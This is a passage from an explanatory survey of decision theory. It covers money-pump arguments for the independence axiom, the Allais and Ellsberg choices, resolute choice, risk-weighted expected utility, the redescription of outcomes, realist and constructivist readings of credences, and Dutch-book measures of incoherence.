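Elga concluded that rational credences are precise. An agent can also have complete preferences while keeping a set of probabilities, by valuing each option at its lowest expected value in the set. Such an agent would refuse either of Elga's bets if it were offered alone. But if it looks ahead, it takes both, because it foresees that it would accept the second after accepting the first and refuse the second after refusing the first. This agent dislikes uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that, under very general conditions, anyone who is averse to ambiguity or seeks it is vulnerable to a different money pump.

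## The independence axiom and choice over time

An agent that dislikes ambiguity violates independence, the axiom that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. It need not violate completeness, because it can still rank every pair of options. Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 published the best-known objections to independence. Each described a set of choices that violates the axiom, which many people make and some defend after reflection.

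### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

Suppose an organizer will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. A player chooses between Gambles 1 and 2 and, as a separate problem, between Gambles 3 and 4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
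| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it removes any risk of getting nothing. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. If Gamble 1 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 2, then

u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.89 × u($1M) + 0.01 × u($0)

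and subtracting 0.89 × u($1M) from both sides gives

0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0)

If Gamble 4 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 3, then

0.10 × u($5M) + 0.90 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1M) + 0.89 × u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u($0) from both sides gives the opposite of the previous inequality. The gambles in each pair differ only on tickets 1–11, and they differ there in the same way in both pairs. The preference reverses because of what tickets 12–100 pay, although they pay the same whichever gamble the player chooses.

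Savage made these choices himself before deciding they were a mistake. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes Savage's comparison with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, since the difference seems trifling, but then realizes he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for a car he already had.

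In Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn from it is red than if it is black. They would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. If they prefer $100 to nothing and maximize expected utility, the first preference requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red). No probabilities satisfy both conditions. But the choices fit a rule that values each bet at its lowest expected value across the possible mixes of black and yellow balls. The preferred bets have known chances of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow", while the chance could be as low as 0 for black and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

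### From a change of plan to a sure loss

Suppose the player makes the Allais choices and would also take $1 million for certain (A) over a 10/11 chance of $5 million (B). The organizer draws a ticket but at first announces only whether its number is 11 or lower. If the number is higher, the player gets nothing. If it is 11 or lower, she chooses between A and B.

Before the announcement, planning to take A amounts to choosing Gamble 3, and planning to take B amounts to choosing Gamble 4. She therefore plans to take B. But if the number is 11 or lower, she faces a simple choice between A and B, and takes A.

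This change of plan isn't yet a loss. She ends up with Gamble 3 when she preferred Gamble 4, but neither dominates the other, because Gamble 3 pays more if the ticket is number 1. She gets a dominated result only if someone charges her for changing her mind. *Money pumping*, a forum post, describes a simple way to do this. She starts with Gamble 3 and pays a small fee to exchange it for Gamble 4 before the announcement. If the number is 11 or lower, she pays again to exchange B for A. Either way, she ends up with what Gamble 3 would have given her, minus one or two fees. The post calls this a weak money pump because it works only once for each lottery, whereas an exploiter can repeat a pump against cyclic preferences.

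The post also concedes that an agent who looks ahead can avoid the loss. If the player foresees that she would exchange B for A, she knows that paying for Gamble 4 would only lead back to Gamble 3, so she refuses.

Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump works on players who look ahead. This time she starts with Gamble 4, and the exploiter makes up to two offers:

1. Before the announcement, she can pay a small fee to keep Gamble 4 and receive no further offers.
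2. If she refuses and the number is 11 or lower, she can exchange B for A.

She reasons by backward induction, starting with the second offer. She would accept it because she prefers A to B, so refusing the first offer would leave her with Gamble 3, which gives her A if the number is 11 or lower and nothing otherwise. She prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 even after a small enough fee, so she pays the fee, in effect to stop the exploiter from making the second offer. But she could have kept Gamble 4 for free by refusing both offers. The same draw determines the prize either way, so she is worse off by the fee whichever ticket comes up.

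This argument needs a preference between A and B, which the Allais choices don't settle. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, avoids this by generalizing an argument from Howard Raiffa. The organizer tosses a coin before drawing the ticket. If it lands heads, the player has Gamble 2 and can pay to exchange it for Gamble 1. If it lands tails, she has Gamble 3 and can pay to exchange it for Gamble 4. With Allais preferences, she pays in both cases. Yet with or without the exchanges, her chances before the toss are 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing, so she pays a fee without improving her chances. An exploiter can also offer, before the toss, to cancel the exchanges for a smaller fee. If the player looks ahead, she will accept, which leaves her worse off in every state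 than if she had refused every offer.

The coin argument also applies to Ellsberg's urn. On heads, the player can pay to exchange a bet on black for one on red. On tails, she can pay to exchange a bet on "red or yellow" for one on "black or yellow". She wins on one side of the coin and loses on the other whatever the colour of the ball, with or without the exchanges.

### Two strengths of independence

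The Independence Money Pump supports only a weak version of the axiom, which says that if an agent prefers A to B, it doesn't prefer a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. The strong version requires the agent to prefer the mixture with A, whereas the weak version also allows indifference.

Gustafsson shows that the weak version of independence isn't enough for expected utility theory, even combined with completeness, transitivity and continuity. The counterexample is an implausible theory with good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes. The value of a lottery is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. This theory satisfies all four axioms and ranks a good outcome above a neutral one. But it gives a value of zero both to an even chance of a good or a cancelling outcome and to an even chance of a neutral or a cancelling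 outcome, whereas expected utility theory would rank the first lottery higher.

To support the strong version, Gustafsson reduces the remaining violations to the kind the pump already covers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between their mixtures with C. Let A− be a slightly soured version of A that the agent still prefers to B. If souring one possible result of a lottery always makes the lottery worse, the mixture with A− is worse than the mixture with A and, by transitivity, worse than the mixture with B. The agent therefore prefers A− to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A−, so the exploiter can run the pump.

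The premise about souring is a case of the strong version of independence, but it is easy to accept because people who make the Allais choices also dislike having less money. The argument's reliance on completeness, which rules out preferential gaps between the mixtures, is a bigger weakness. In 2020, Gustafsson himself thought that arguments of this kind probably couldn't establish completeness. He has since proposed the Precaution pump, but its premises are more controversial than those of the Independence pump.

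### Hammond's argument from consequences

One can also derive independence without an exploiter. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, considers rules for choosing in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. He puts three conditions on such a rule:

- Unrestricted domain: The rule covers every possible finite tree.
- Consistency: At any point in a tree, the rule allows the same choices as it would if the part of the tree still ahead were a complete tree.
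- Consequentialism: If two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, the rule selects the same lotteries in both.

In one tree, the player chooses between Gambles 3 and 4 at the start. In another, she chooses between A and B if the number is 11 or lower. The same two lotteries are available in both trees, so by consequentialism she should choose Gamble 4 in the first tree if and only if she should take B in the second. By consistency, she should take B in the second tree if and only if she should take it in a direct choice between A and B. So her choice between the gambles must match her choice between A and B, as independence requires.

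Hammond's conditions also imply a complete and transitive ranking, and adding continuity gives expected utility. The completeness is thin, because the rule must allow some choice in every decision tree and Hammond treats whatever it allows as a preference.

The crucial premise, which Gustafsson's pumps also use, is separability, the requirement that a choice depend only on what can still be reached. Without it, the player needn't treat the choice after the announcement as a direct choice between A and B. Hammond considers his consistency condition almost tautological, because an agent who comes to choose faces only the remaining tree. If an earlier resolution still matters to the agent, Hammond would count keeping it among the consequences.

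*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* gives another reason for the premise. If being rational means doing what makes most sense from one's present perspective, then what one did or cared about last week isn't relevant to what one should do now. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticizes Hammond's argument but offers a replacement modelled on Dutch books over time.

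### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objects that such arguments assume, for choices over time, a version of the separability that critics of independence reject. Someone who makes the Allais choices doesn't evaluate tickets 1–11 in isolation from the other 89, and Machina sees no reason for her to start doing so when she learns that the number is 11 or lower.

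*Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarizes Machina's view that an agent derives its later preferences from its earlier ones, conditional on the risks it has already borne. The player has borne an 89 per cent risk of getting nothing, so she still treats taking A as completing Gamble 3 and taking B as completing Gamble 4, and she prefers B. Her choice matches her plan, so she has no reason to pay the exploiter.

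Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. If the coin favours the daughter, the son might ask her to toss again. He could point out that she still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. The natural answer is that he has had his chance. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences (1990)* likewise calls Machina's reply to Hammond quite compelling.

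The mother's answer is persuasive because the earlier toss was fair to her son. It is harder to see why a risk that has passed should matter to a player who cares only about money. Suppose a second player has the same tastes and the same choice between A and B, but tickets 12–100 would have paid her $1 million. On Machina's view, the two players may have to choose differently, even though neither can now get anything from those tickets. They might also have to know about much earlier risks, such as the chance that they would never enter the lottery. These implications make separability attractive, but someone can accept them if they already think that what might have happened affects the value of what did happen.

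### Six ways to be resolute

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan adopted earlier, even if one would now choose differently without the plan. A resolute player decides at the start to refuse both of the exploiter's offers. When the second offer comes, she keeps B, so she gets Gamble 4 without paying. McClennen's case is practical, since the resolute player does better by her initial preferences than a player who pays the fee.

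Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of what happens when a resolute agent keeps to a plan, and has a different objection to each:

| Form | What happens at the second offer | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | She prefers A but keeps B. | It is irrational to act against one's overall preference at the time. |
| Revision | Adopting the plan has made her prefer B. | Having to change her preferences to escape suggests that the original ones were irrational. |
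| Constraint | The plan has made her unable to take A. | People can still depart from their plans. |
| Second-order | She prefers A, but a further preference for steadfastness prevails. | Her overall preferences should already include any such preference. |
| Fine-grained | She prefers "B and keeping to the plan" to "A and abandoning it". | The bare fact that she once made a plan gives her no reason to follow it. |
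| Conservative | She follows the plan only if she doesn't prefer to depart from it. | She prefers A, so this form doesn't help her. |

He also objects that revision and constraint each add an option to the decision tree. An agent who can change her preferences or bind herself at the first offer faces a different decision problem, and the exploiter could make the extra option too expensive to be worthwhile.

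The conservative form does help agents with preferential gaps, such as the walker with the umbrella and the coat. Gustafsson objects that departing from a plan doesn't seem irrational if one has no preference for following it. Even if so, the walker is still free to follow her plan.

A defender of the counter-preferential form can say that keeping B completes a plan the player preferred to the alternatives. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason when she made the plan, but that at the second offer the alternative to B is $1 million for certain, no longer Gamble 3 or paying a fee. His reply seems right if her preference for A includes everything she cares about. McClennen's practical argument shows that she benefits from being *disposed* to keep B, but concluding that keeping it is rational takes a further step.

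Machina's agent is closest to the fine-grained form, but she avoids Gustafsson's objection to caring about plans for their own sake, because she cares about the risk she has borne. Gustafsson's point about sunk costs does apply to her, but it again assumes separability, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects independence for Machina's reasons.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices with a general theory in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Besides probabilities and utilities, her agents have a risk function r, which determines how much weight they give to a chance of doing better. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If we list the outcomes of a gamble from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

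REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because any improvement that isn't certain gets less weight than its probability.

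Suppose a cautious player with r(p) = p² has utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. In Gamble 2, she has a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million and a 0.10 chance of $5 million. The gamble is therefore worth 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, slightly less than a certain $1 million.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
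| Gamble 2 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

She makes the Allais choices, whereas someone who maximizes expected utility with the same utilities prefers Gambles 2 and 4.

Unlike the first player, she prefers B to A in a direct choice, since B is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. The exploiter must therefore start her with Gamble 1, a certain $1 million, and threaten to offer B for A if the number is 11 or lower. She would accept, which would turn her certain million into Gamble 2, so she prefers to pay a small fee now and keep the million.

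Buchak can't easily reject the dominance premise in the coin argument because, as Gustafsson notes, she accepts stochastic dominance. On this principle, one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a higher chance of reaching some level. Paying a fee for the same chances violates the principle. Her defenders therefore need to explain what is wrong with the assumptions about choice over time, and they have two main options.

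One option is to keep separability and defend paying the fee. The player knows that she will take B if she gets the chance, so she can't rely on a plan to refuse both offers. Her change of attitude can also be defended. Before the announcement, exchanging A for B would add a 1 per cent risk of nothing in return for a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Afterwards, it would add a 9 per cent risk in return for a 91 per cent chance. The ratio is the same, but an agent who gives special weight to certainty can reasonably treat the two exchanges differently. Gustafsson would answer, as he did for cyclic preferences, that her own preferences prevent her from keeping the million for free.

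The other option is to reject separability and evaluate whole plans. This fits the theory's motivation better, because a guaranteed minimum is a feature of a whole plan, not of any one branch. The player then pays nothing and keeps A, because she had a guaranteed million before the draw. But she must keep A even though she would take B in a direct choice, so the objections to Machina and McClennen apply to her too. Neither option shows that the Allais choices have no drawbacks, but whether those drawbacks make the choices irrational depends mostly on separability.

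### Is it worse to give up independence than completeness?

According to the *Editors' note* to the debate that followed, Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that abandoning independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices, and that Isaac Levi's way of abandoning completeness avoids this.

The first player, for example, prefers $1 million to B, so suppose she is indifferent between B and $900,000. Before the announcement, she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and Gamble 3 to the same gamble with a prize of $900,000. Replacing B with $900,000 in Gamble 4 therefore makes her prospects worse by her present preferences, although she will consider the two equally good if she gets to choose between them.

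This can't happen to an agent whose preferential gaps come from a set of utility functions. Such an agent is indifferent between two options only if they have the same expected utility under every function, so replacing one with the other in a lottery doesn't change the lottery's expected utility under any of them.

McClennen and Hammond both replied to Seidenfeld. McClennen would give up independence and let agents be resolute, so that the player may take into account what came before the announcement when she values what she gets after it. Hammond's theorem counts against giving up either independence or completeness, because his conditions imply both. Wlodek Rabinowicz later objected that Seidenfeld had assumed something too close to independence: that a plan remains acceptable when one replaces a later option with another that the agent will consider equally good.

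Rabinowicz's objection weakens Seidenfeld's argument, but money pumps give another reason to think the two axioms differ. An agent with gaps in its preferences can follow Thornley's policy and avoid losses without acting against those preferences. But to keep Gamble 4 for free, the player must refuse $1 million that she prefers to B, unless the plan or the risks she has borne change her preferences.

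## What counts as an outcome and what a utility function describes

Some replies to the money pumps, including the fine-grained form of resolute choice, depend on describing outcomes in more detail. If agents can always do this, they can avoid violating any of the axioms. The money-pump arguments therefore need a rule about which descriptions are acceptable.

### The traveller who stays at home

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from Broome. A traveller called Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He can explain this cycle. Cities bore him, so he would rather stay at home than go to Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome. But he thinks staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, whereas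 going to Rome instead would be cultured.

The cycle disappears if we distinguish two ways of staying at home. Maurice then ranks four outcomes, from best to worst:

1. Home, having refused Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having refused the mountains

The economist Amartya Sen described a similar case, in which a guest chooses between two desserts and the host takes the other. The guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that the guest's preferences stop being cyclic once the outcomes include politeness.

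But the method works just as well for preferences that seem unreasonable. Filipović's investor, Herb, wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences aren't cyclic either.

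The method can make any sequence of choices count as coherent, even those of the coffee drinker who pays the waiter. Suppose each outcome includes a complete record of what the agent was offered and what it chose. We give a utility of 1 to every record in which the agent always chooses as it actually would, and 0 to every other record. At each step, the option the agent takes has an expected utility of 1 and every alternative has 0. The agent therefore maximizes expected utility, and preferences that match these utilities satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

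The axioms still constrain preferences among the new outcomes, but nobody could act on many of them. Maurice can never choose between "home, having refused Rome" and "home, having refused the mountains", because no single choice offers both. Broome concluded that, without a limit on redescription, transitivity does not constrain the preferences people can act on.

### Which differences count?

Broome was arguing against a view named after David Hume, which holds that no preference is irrational by itself and that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent with each other. He proposed two ways to limit how outcomes can be redescribed, and both conflict with this view. One is to distinguish outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction, but require indifference between outcomes that don't differ in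 that way.

The two proposals have the same effect. Suppose it isn't really cowardly to refuse the mountains. Under the first proposal, Maurice has only three outcomes and his preferences are cyclic. Under the second, he has four, but must be indifferent between the top and bottom of his list, which transitivity forbids. If refusing is cowardly, and this makes staying at home worse, both proposals allow his preferences.

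The drawback is that we need to know which preferences are reasonable before we can test them for consistency. Filipović argues that this is hard even in cases close to Broome's. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but would watch a documentary about mountains at home and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether this feeling makes staying at home worse in the relevant sense, we seem to need to know already whether he may rationally distinguish the two ways of staying at home. If feeling silly is enough to justify the distinction, it is unclear why Herb's hatred isn't.

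Gustafsson adopts a version of Broome's principle, on which two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Without it, the coffee drinker could escape the Upfront pump by preferring B to "A− when I could have kept A", since she would then refuse the first offer and end up with B. Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to distinguish A− from "A− when I could have kept A", so she isn't entitled to this preference.

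This answer is open to doubt, because many people resent paying for something they could have had for free. Gustafsson can say that the lost money is already part of A−, and that resenting it as well counts the same loss twice. Even if that is right, it is a judgment about what people may reasonably care about, so the money-pump argument doesn't show that the structure of cyclic preferences is enough to make them irrational.

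James Dreier tried to avoid such judgments by asking what the agent actually cares about. If Maurice would prefer "home, having refused Rome" to mountaineering, supposing he could somehow choose between them, he distinguishes the two ways of staying at home. If he hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it but doesn't care about the difference, his preferences are irrational.

Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She has no reason to prefer any way of staying at home to the mountains, so she fails Dreier's test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could ask about the two ways of visiting Rome instead, but Mamou points out that agents would then have to consider many impossible choices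 to establish that they are rational.

Mamou proposes separating the question of whether an agent's preferences are consistent from the question of which descriptions of the options are correct. Decision theory answers the first, assuming that the description it is given includes everything the agent cares about. Answering the second would require a different theory, which nobody has yet developed. This division preserves the Humean view within decision theory, but leaves open whether Maurice is rational until someone develops the second theory.

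Even standard evidence of irrationality depends on how we describe the outcomes. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, subjects imagine a disease that will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. Most prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the same options are described as "400 people will die" and a one-third chance that nobody will die, most prefer the gamble. These preferences are inconsistent only if "200 are saved" and "400 die" are the same outcome. Under Broome's principle they are the same, since the wording is no reason to prefer either. Under Dreier's test they are the same only for subjects who don't care about the wording, though that is probably nearly all of them.

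If what the agent cares about determines what counts as an outcome, the theory never rules out a preference by itself, but it is also very permissive. Herb passes Dreier's test if his hatred is sincere. An observer who sees only the choices of a person or an AI system can't show that the agent is incoherent without knowing what it cares about.

Filipović prefers to leave the outcomes as they were and deny that transitivity is a universal requirement. It might apply, for example, to investments made for profit but not to holidays. This condemns Herb and excuses Maurice, but deciding where transitivity applies still seems to require the same judgments about reasons.

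Jeffrey's theory doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose "home without cowardice" has a desirability of 9, Rome 6, mountaineering 4 and "home with cowardice" 1. If Maurice considers the two ways of staying at home equally likely, the proposition "I stay at home" has a desirability of 5. This gives it a single place in his ranking, between Rome and mountaineering, so there is no cycle. But as Mamou notes, the ranking doesn't determine whether Maurice was entitled to distinguish the two ways of staying at home.

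### A parent with one treat

Redescription can also protect independence. The mother in Machina's example is indifferent between giving a treat to her son and giving it to her daughter, but she would rather toss a coin than pick a child. If we mix each option 50-50 with giving the treat to the daughter, the first becomes the coin toss and the second stays the same. Independence therefore requires the mother to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the treat to her daughter, but she prefers the coin toss.

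The usual reply is that getting the treat through a fair toss is a better outcome for a child than getting it because the mother picked that child. Suppose the first outcome has a utility of 2 and the second has a utility of 1. The toss then has an expected utility of 2, and the mother satisfies independence. This also explains why she doesn't toss again when the coin favours her daughter, because giving her daughter the treat now has a utility of 2 and another toss would gain nothing. Machina lets past risks affect the mother's later preferences, whereas this reply makes them part of the outcome. The two accounts predict the same behaviour but disagree about whether she violates independence.

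Her case is easier to accept than Herb's because fairness is a good reason to distinguish outcomes and she obviously cares about it. But the theorem also requires her to rank every lottery over the new outcomes, including one certain to result in "my daughter gets the treat through a fair toss". A toss that is certain to favour the daughter isn't fair, so this lottery is impossible, like the good omelet made with a rotten egg.

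One could treat the Allais choices the same way, by counting "nothing, when I could have had $1 million" as worse than "nothing". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory*, examine how well such redescriptions defend the axioms. According to Schwarz, they consider it "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way. Schwarz would rather keep the simple expected utility rule and look for constraints on the utility function, but grants that assigning utilities only to material goods and changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. An economist predicting purchases and a philosopher asking what is rational may therefore mean different things by "utility".

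### Realists and constructivists

However we describe the outcomes, a representation theorem assigns them utilities, and Savage's also assigns credences to events. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft by the philosopher Edward Elliott, distinguishes two views of what these numbers describe. Realists think credences are psychological states that exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. Constructivists think preferences are basic and the numbers only summarize patterns in them. Patrick Maher, for instance, called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences".

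Constructivists can explain where the numbers come from without relying on introspection. But Meacham and Weisberg (2010) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that something can be representable in a certain way without being that way. We can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's credences and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, and knows how to, but still prefers to keep her safe. The representation theorem still assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

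Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek make a related objection with a Zen monk who has beliefs about the mountains around him but is indifferent between all outcomes. If every outcome has the same utility, every probability function fits his preferences equally well, so we can't infer his beliefs from them. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat credence as a basic concept instead of defining it in terms of preferences. A constructivist could appeal to the preferences the monk would have if he began to want things. But this seems to assume that he already has beliefs that would combine with those wants to produce the preferences.

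### Zynda's example

Realists have a problem of their own, which Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raised. Suppose an agent maximizes expected utility with a probability function p. We can replace p with

b(E) = 9 × p(E) + 1

and replace the expected utility of an act with

the sum, over all events E, of b(E) × u(the outcome of the act in E) − u(the outcome of the act in E)

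Each term equals 9 × p(E) × u, so the total is nine times the expected utility and every preference stays the same. For the first walker with the umbrella, the numbers are:

| | Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Value of taking the umbrella | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 | 4 |
| Zynda's version | 6.4 | 4.6 | 45 | 36 |

The new beliefs are not probabilities. A certainty gets 10, but 6.4 and 4.6 add up to 11. The scale is partly a matter of convention, since, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes, we merely decided that 1 should stand for certainty. But dividing by 10 gives 0.64 and 0.46, which still add up to more than 1. Savage's theorem guarantees a unique probability function only if we assume that the agent combines beliefs and utilities by the usual rule. (The alternative probabilities in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory don't require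 a change of rule.)

Zynda suggested that only what all such descriptions share is real, and he took this to be the agent's ranking of propositions by confidence. Meacham and Weisberg object that it would then make no sense to say that someone considers one thing *much* more likely than another, or is more confident of it than someone else is. They add that the size of such differences affects behaviour. You would quickly choose whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

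Elliott avoids this conclusion by comparing credence with length. Planks of 2 and 3 metres make 5 metres when laid end to end. If we instead record each length as 10 to the power of the number of metres, the planks measure 100 and 1,000 and their combined length is 100,000, so we multiply lengths instead of adding them. We have only changed the notation, and must rewrite the laws of physics to match; we don't conclude that only the order of lengths is real. In the same way, b and its rule may describe exactly the beliefs that p and the usual rule describe. Probabilism would then require only that *some* probability function can represent an agent's credences, as p does here.

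The draft also proposes a test for whether two theories differ only in notation. One must be able to translate the credences and the utilities separately, number by number, so that every combination yields the same preferences as before. Zynda's version passes, but utilities that vary with the state fail because they are multiplied by P(s)/Q(s), so each new utility depends on the state as well as on the original utility.

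Constructivists and realists also differ over cases involving risk functions like Buchak's. Suppose a second walker's credences are the square roots of the first walker's, about 0.77 in rain and 0.63 in no rain, and she squares them when weighing possible improvements. She then has exactly the same preferences as the first walker. A constructivist sees no difference between the two walkers. On the most natural realist reading, the second walker is too confident of both possibilities and cautious about risk, and the two tendencies cancel out.

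*The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott, 2024) distinguishes two ways to give numerical credences meaning. One uses structure within the beliefs themselves, such as comparisons of confidence. The other uses the way beliefs combine with desires to produce preferences. Elliott favours the second because ordinary uses of credences require more than a ranking. On this view, preferences help measure beliefs without reducing beliefs to them.

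### Ought one to maximize expected utility?

For a constructivist, anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms automatically maximizes expected utility, so saying that one ought to maximize it only means that one ought to satisfy the axioms. A higher expected utility also cannot be the reason to prefer an option, because the utilities only summarize the preferences. The theory can still give advice, because some preferences commit an agent to others. For example, the traveller with the ferry to catch could work out which road to take from how they felt about arriving an hour late.

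For a realist, the claim is more ambitious, because it concerns how preferences should depend on beliefs and desires that the agent has independently of those preferences. The theorem doesn't establish this claim. In an example from Meacham and Weisberg, drinking a glass of old whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones by his actual beliefs and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences may still satisfy every axiom, because a puritan who maximizes expected utility could have the same ones.

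One could close the gap by adding the premise that whenever an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem's numbers describe its actual credences and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise fails whether it is empirical or true by definition. As an empirical claim it has no support, because real people don't satisfy the axioms. Many will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. If the premise is true by definition, everyone who has credences and utilities in the defined sense already maximizes expected utility, so none of them can violate the norm. Meacham and Weisberg also argue that the weaker claim that people ought to act *as if* they maximized expected utility only restates the axioms. That slightly understates the theorem, which shows that a few conditions on preferences determine the form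 of the whole ranking.

The gap remains even for someone who chooses sensibly. Suppose we could measure how strongly the first walker wants each outcome, and found 0 for getting wet, 25 for carrying an umbrella and 100 for staying dry with free hands. The utilities we derived from her preferences, 0, 5 and 10, are the square roots of these numbers. With a 0.6 chance of rain, she takes the umbrella, although leaving it has the higher average strength of desire, 40 rather than 25. A realist who thinks she ought to maximize that average needs an argument that doesn't come from the axioms, because her preferences satisfy all of them.

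## Measures of incoherence and the exploitation of present bias

No real agent satisfies all the axioms exactly. To judge whether this matters, we need to know how far an agent falls short and how much it loses as a result.

### The largest sure loss

If an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, a bookmaker can sell it a £1 ticket on each for 60p, and the agent will lose 20p. With £1,000 tickets it would lose £200, even though its credences would be no more incoherent. A measure of incoherence based on Dutch books must therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets.

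One such measure is the largest loss the bookmaker can guarantee per pound staked, where the stake on a ticket is the amount it pays if it wins. With credences p, truth values t and stakes b (negative where the agent sells, as before), the agent's total loss is

b₁ × (p₁ − t₁) + b₂ × (p₂ − t₂) + … + bₙ × (pₙ − tₙ)

The bookmaker chooses the stakes that maximize the bettor's smallest loss across all possible cases, subject to the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

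In the example, the agent loses 0.6 × b₂ − 0.4 × b₁ if A is true and 0.6 × b₁ − 0.4 × b₂ if A is false. These two losses add up to 0.2 × (b₁ + b₂), which is at most 0.2, so the smaller one can't be more than 0.1. Staking 50p on each ticket guarantees a loss of 0.1, so the agent's degree of incoherence is 0.1.

The same number is also the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones, which are 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.1 away from the agent's. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, proved that the two measures always agree if we define the distance between two sets of credences as the largest single difference. Half of the proof is easy. Suppose some coherent credences are all within 0.1 of the agent's. Bets at the coherent prices can't lose in every case, and the agent's prices are worse by at most 10p per pound staked, so its sure loss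 can't exceed 10p per pound.

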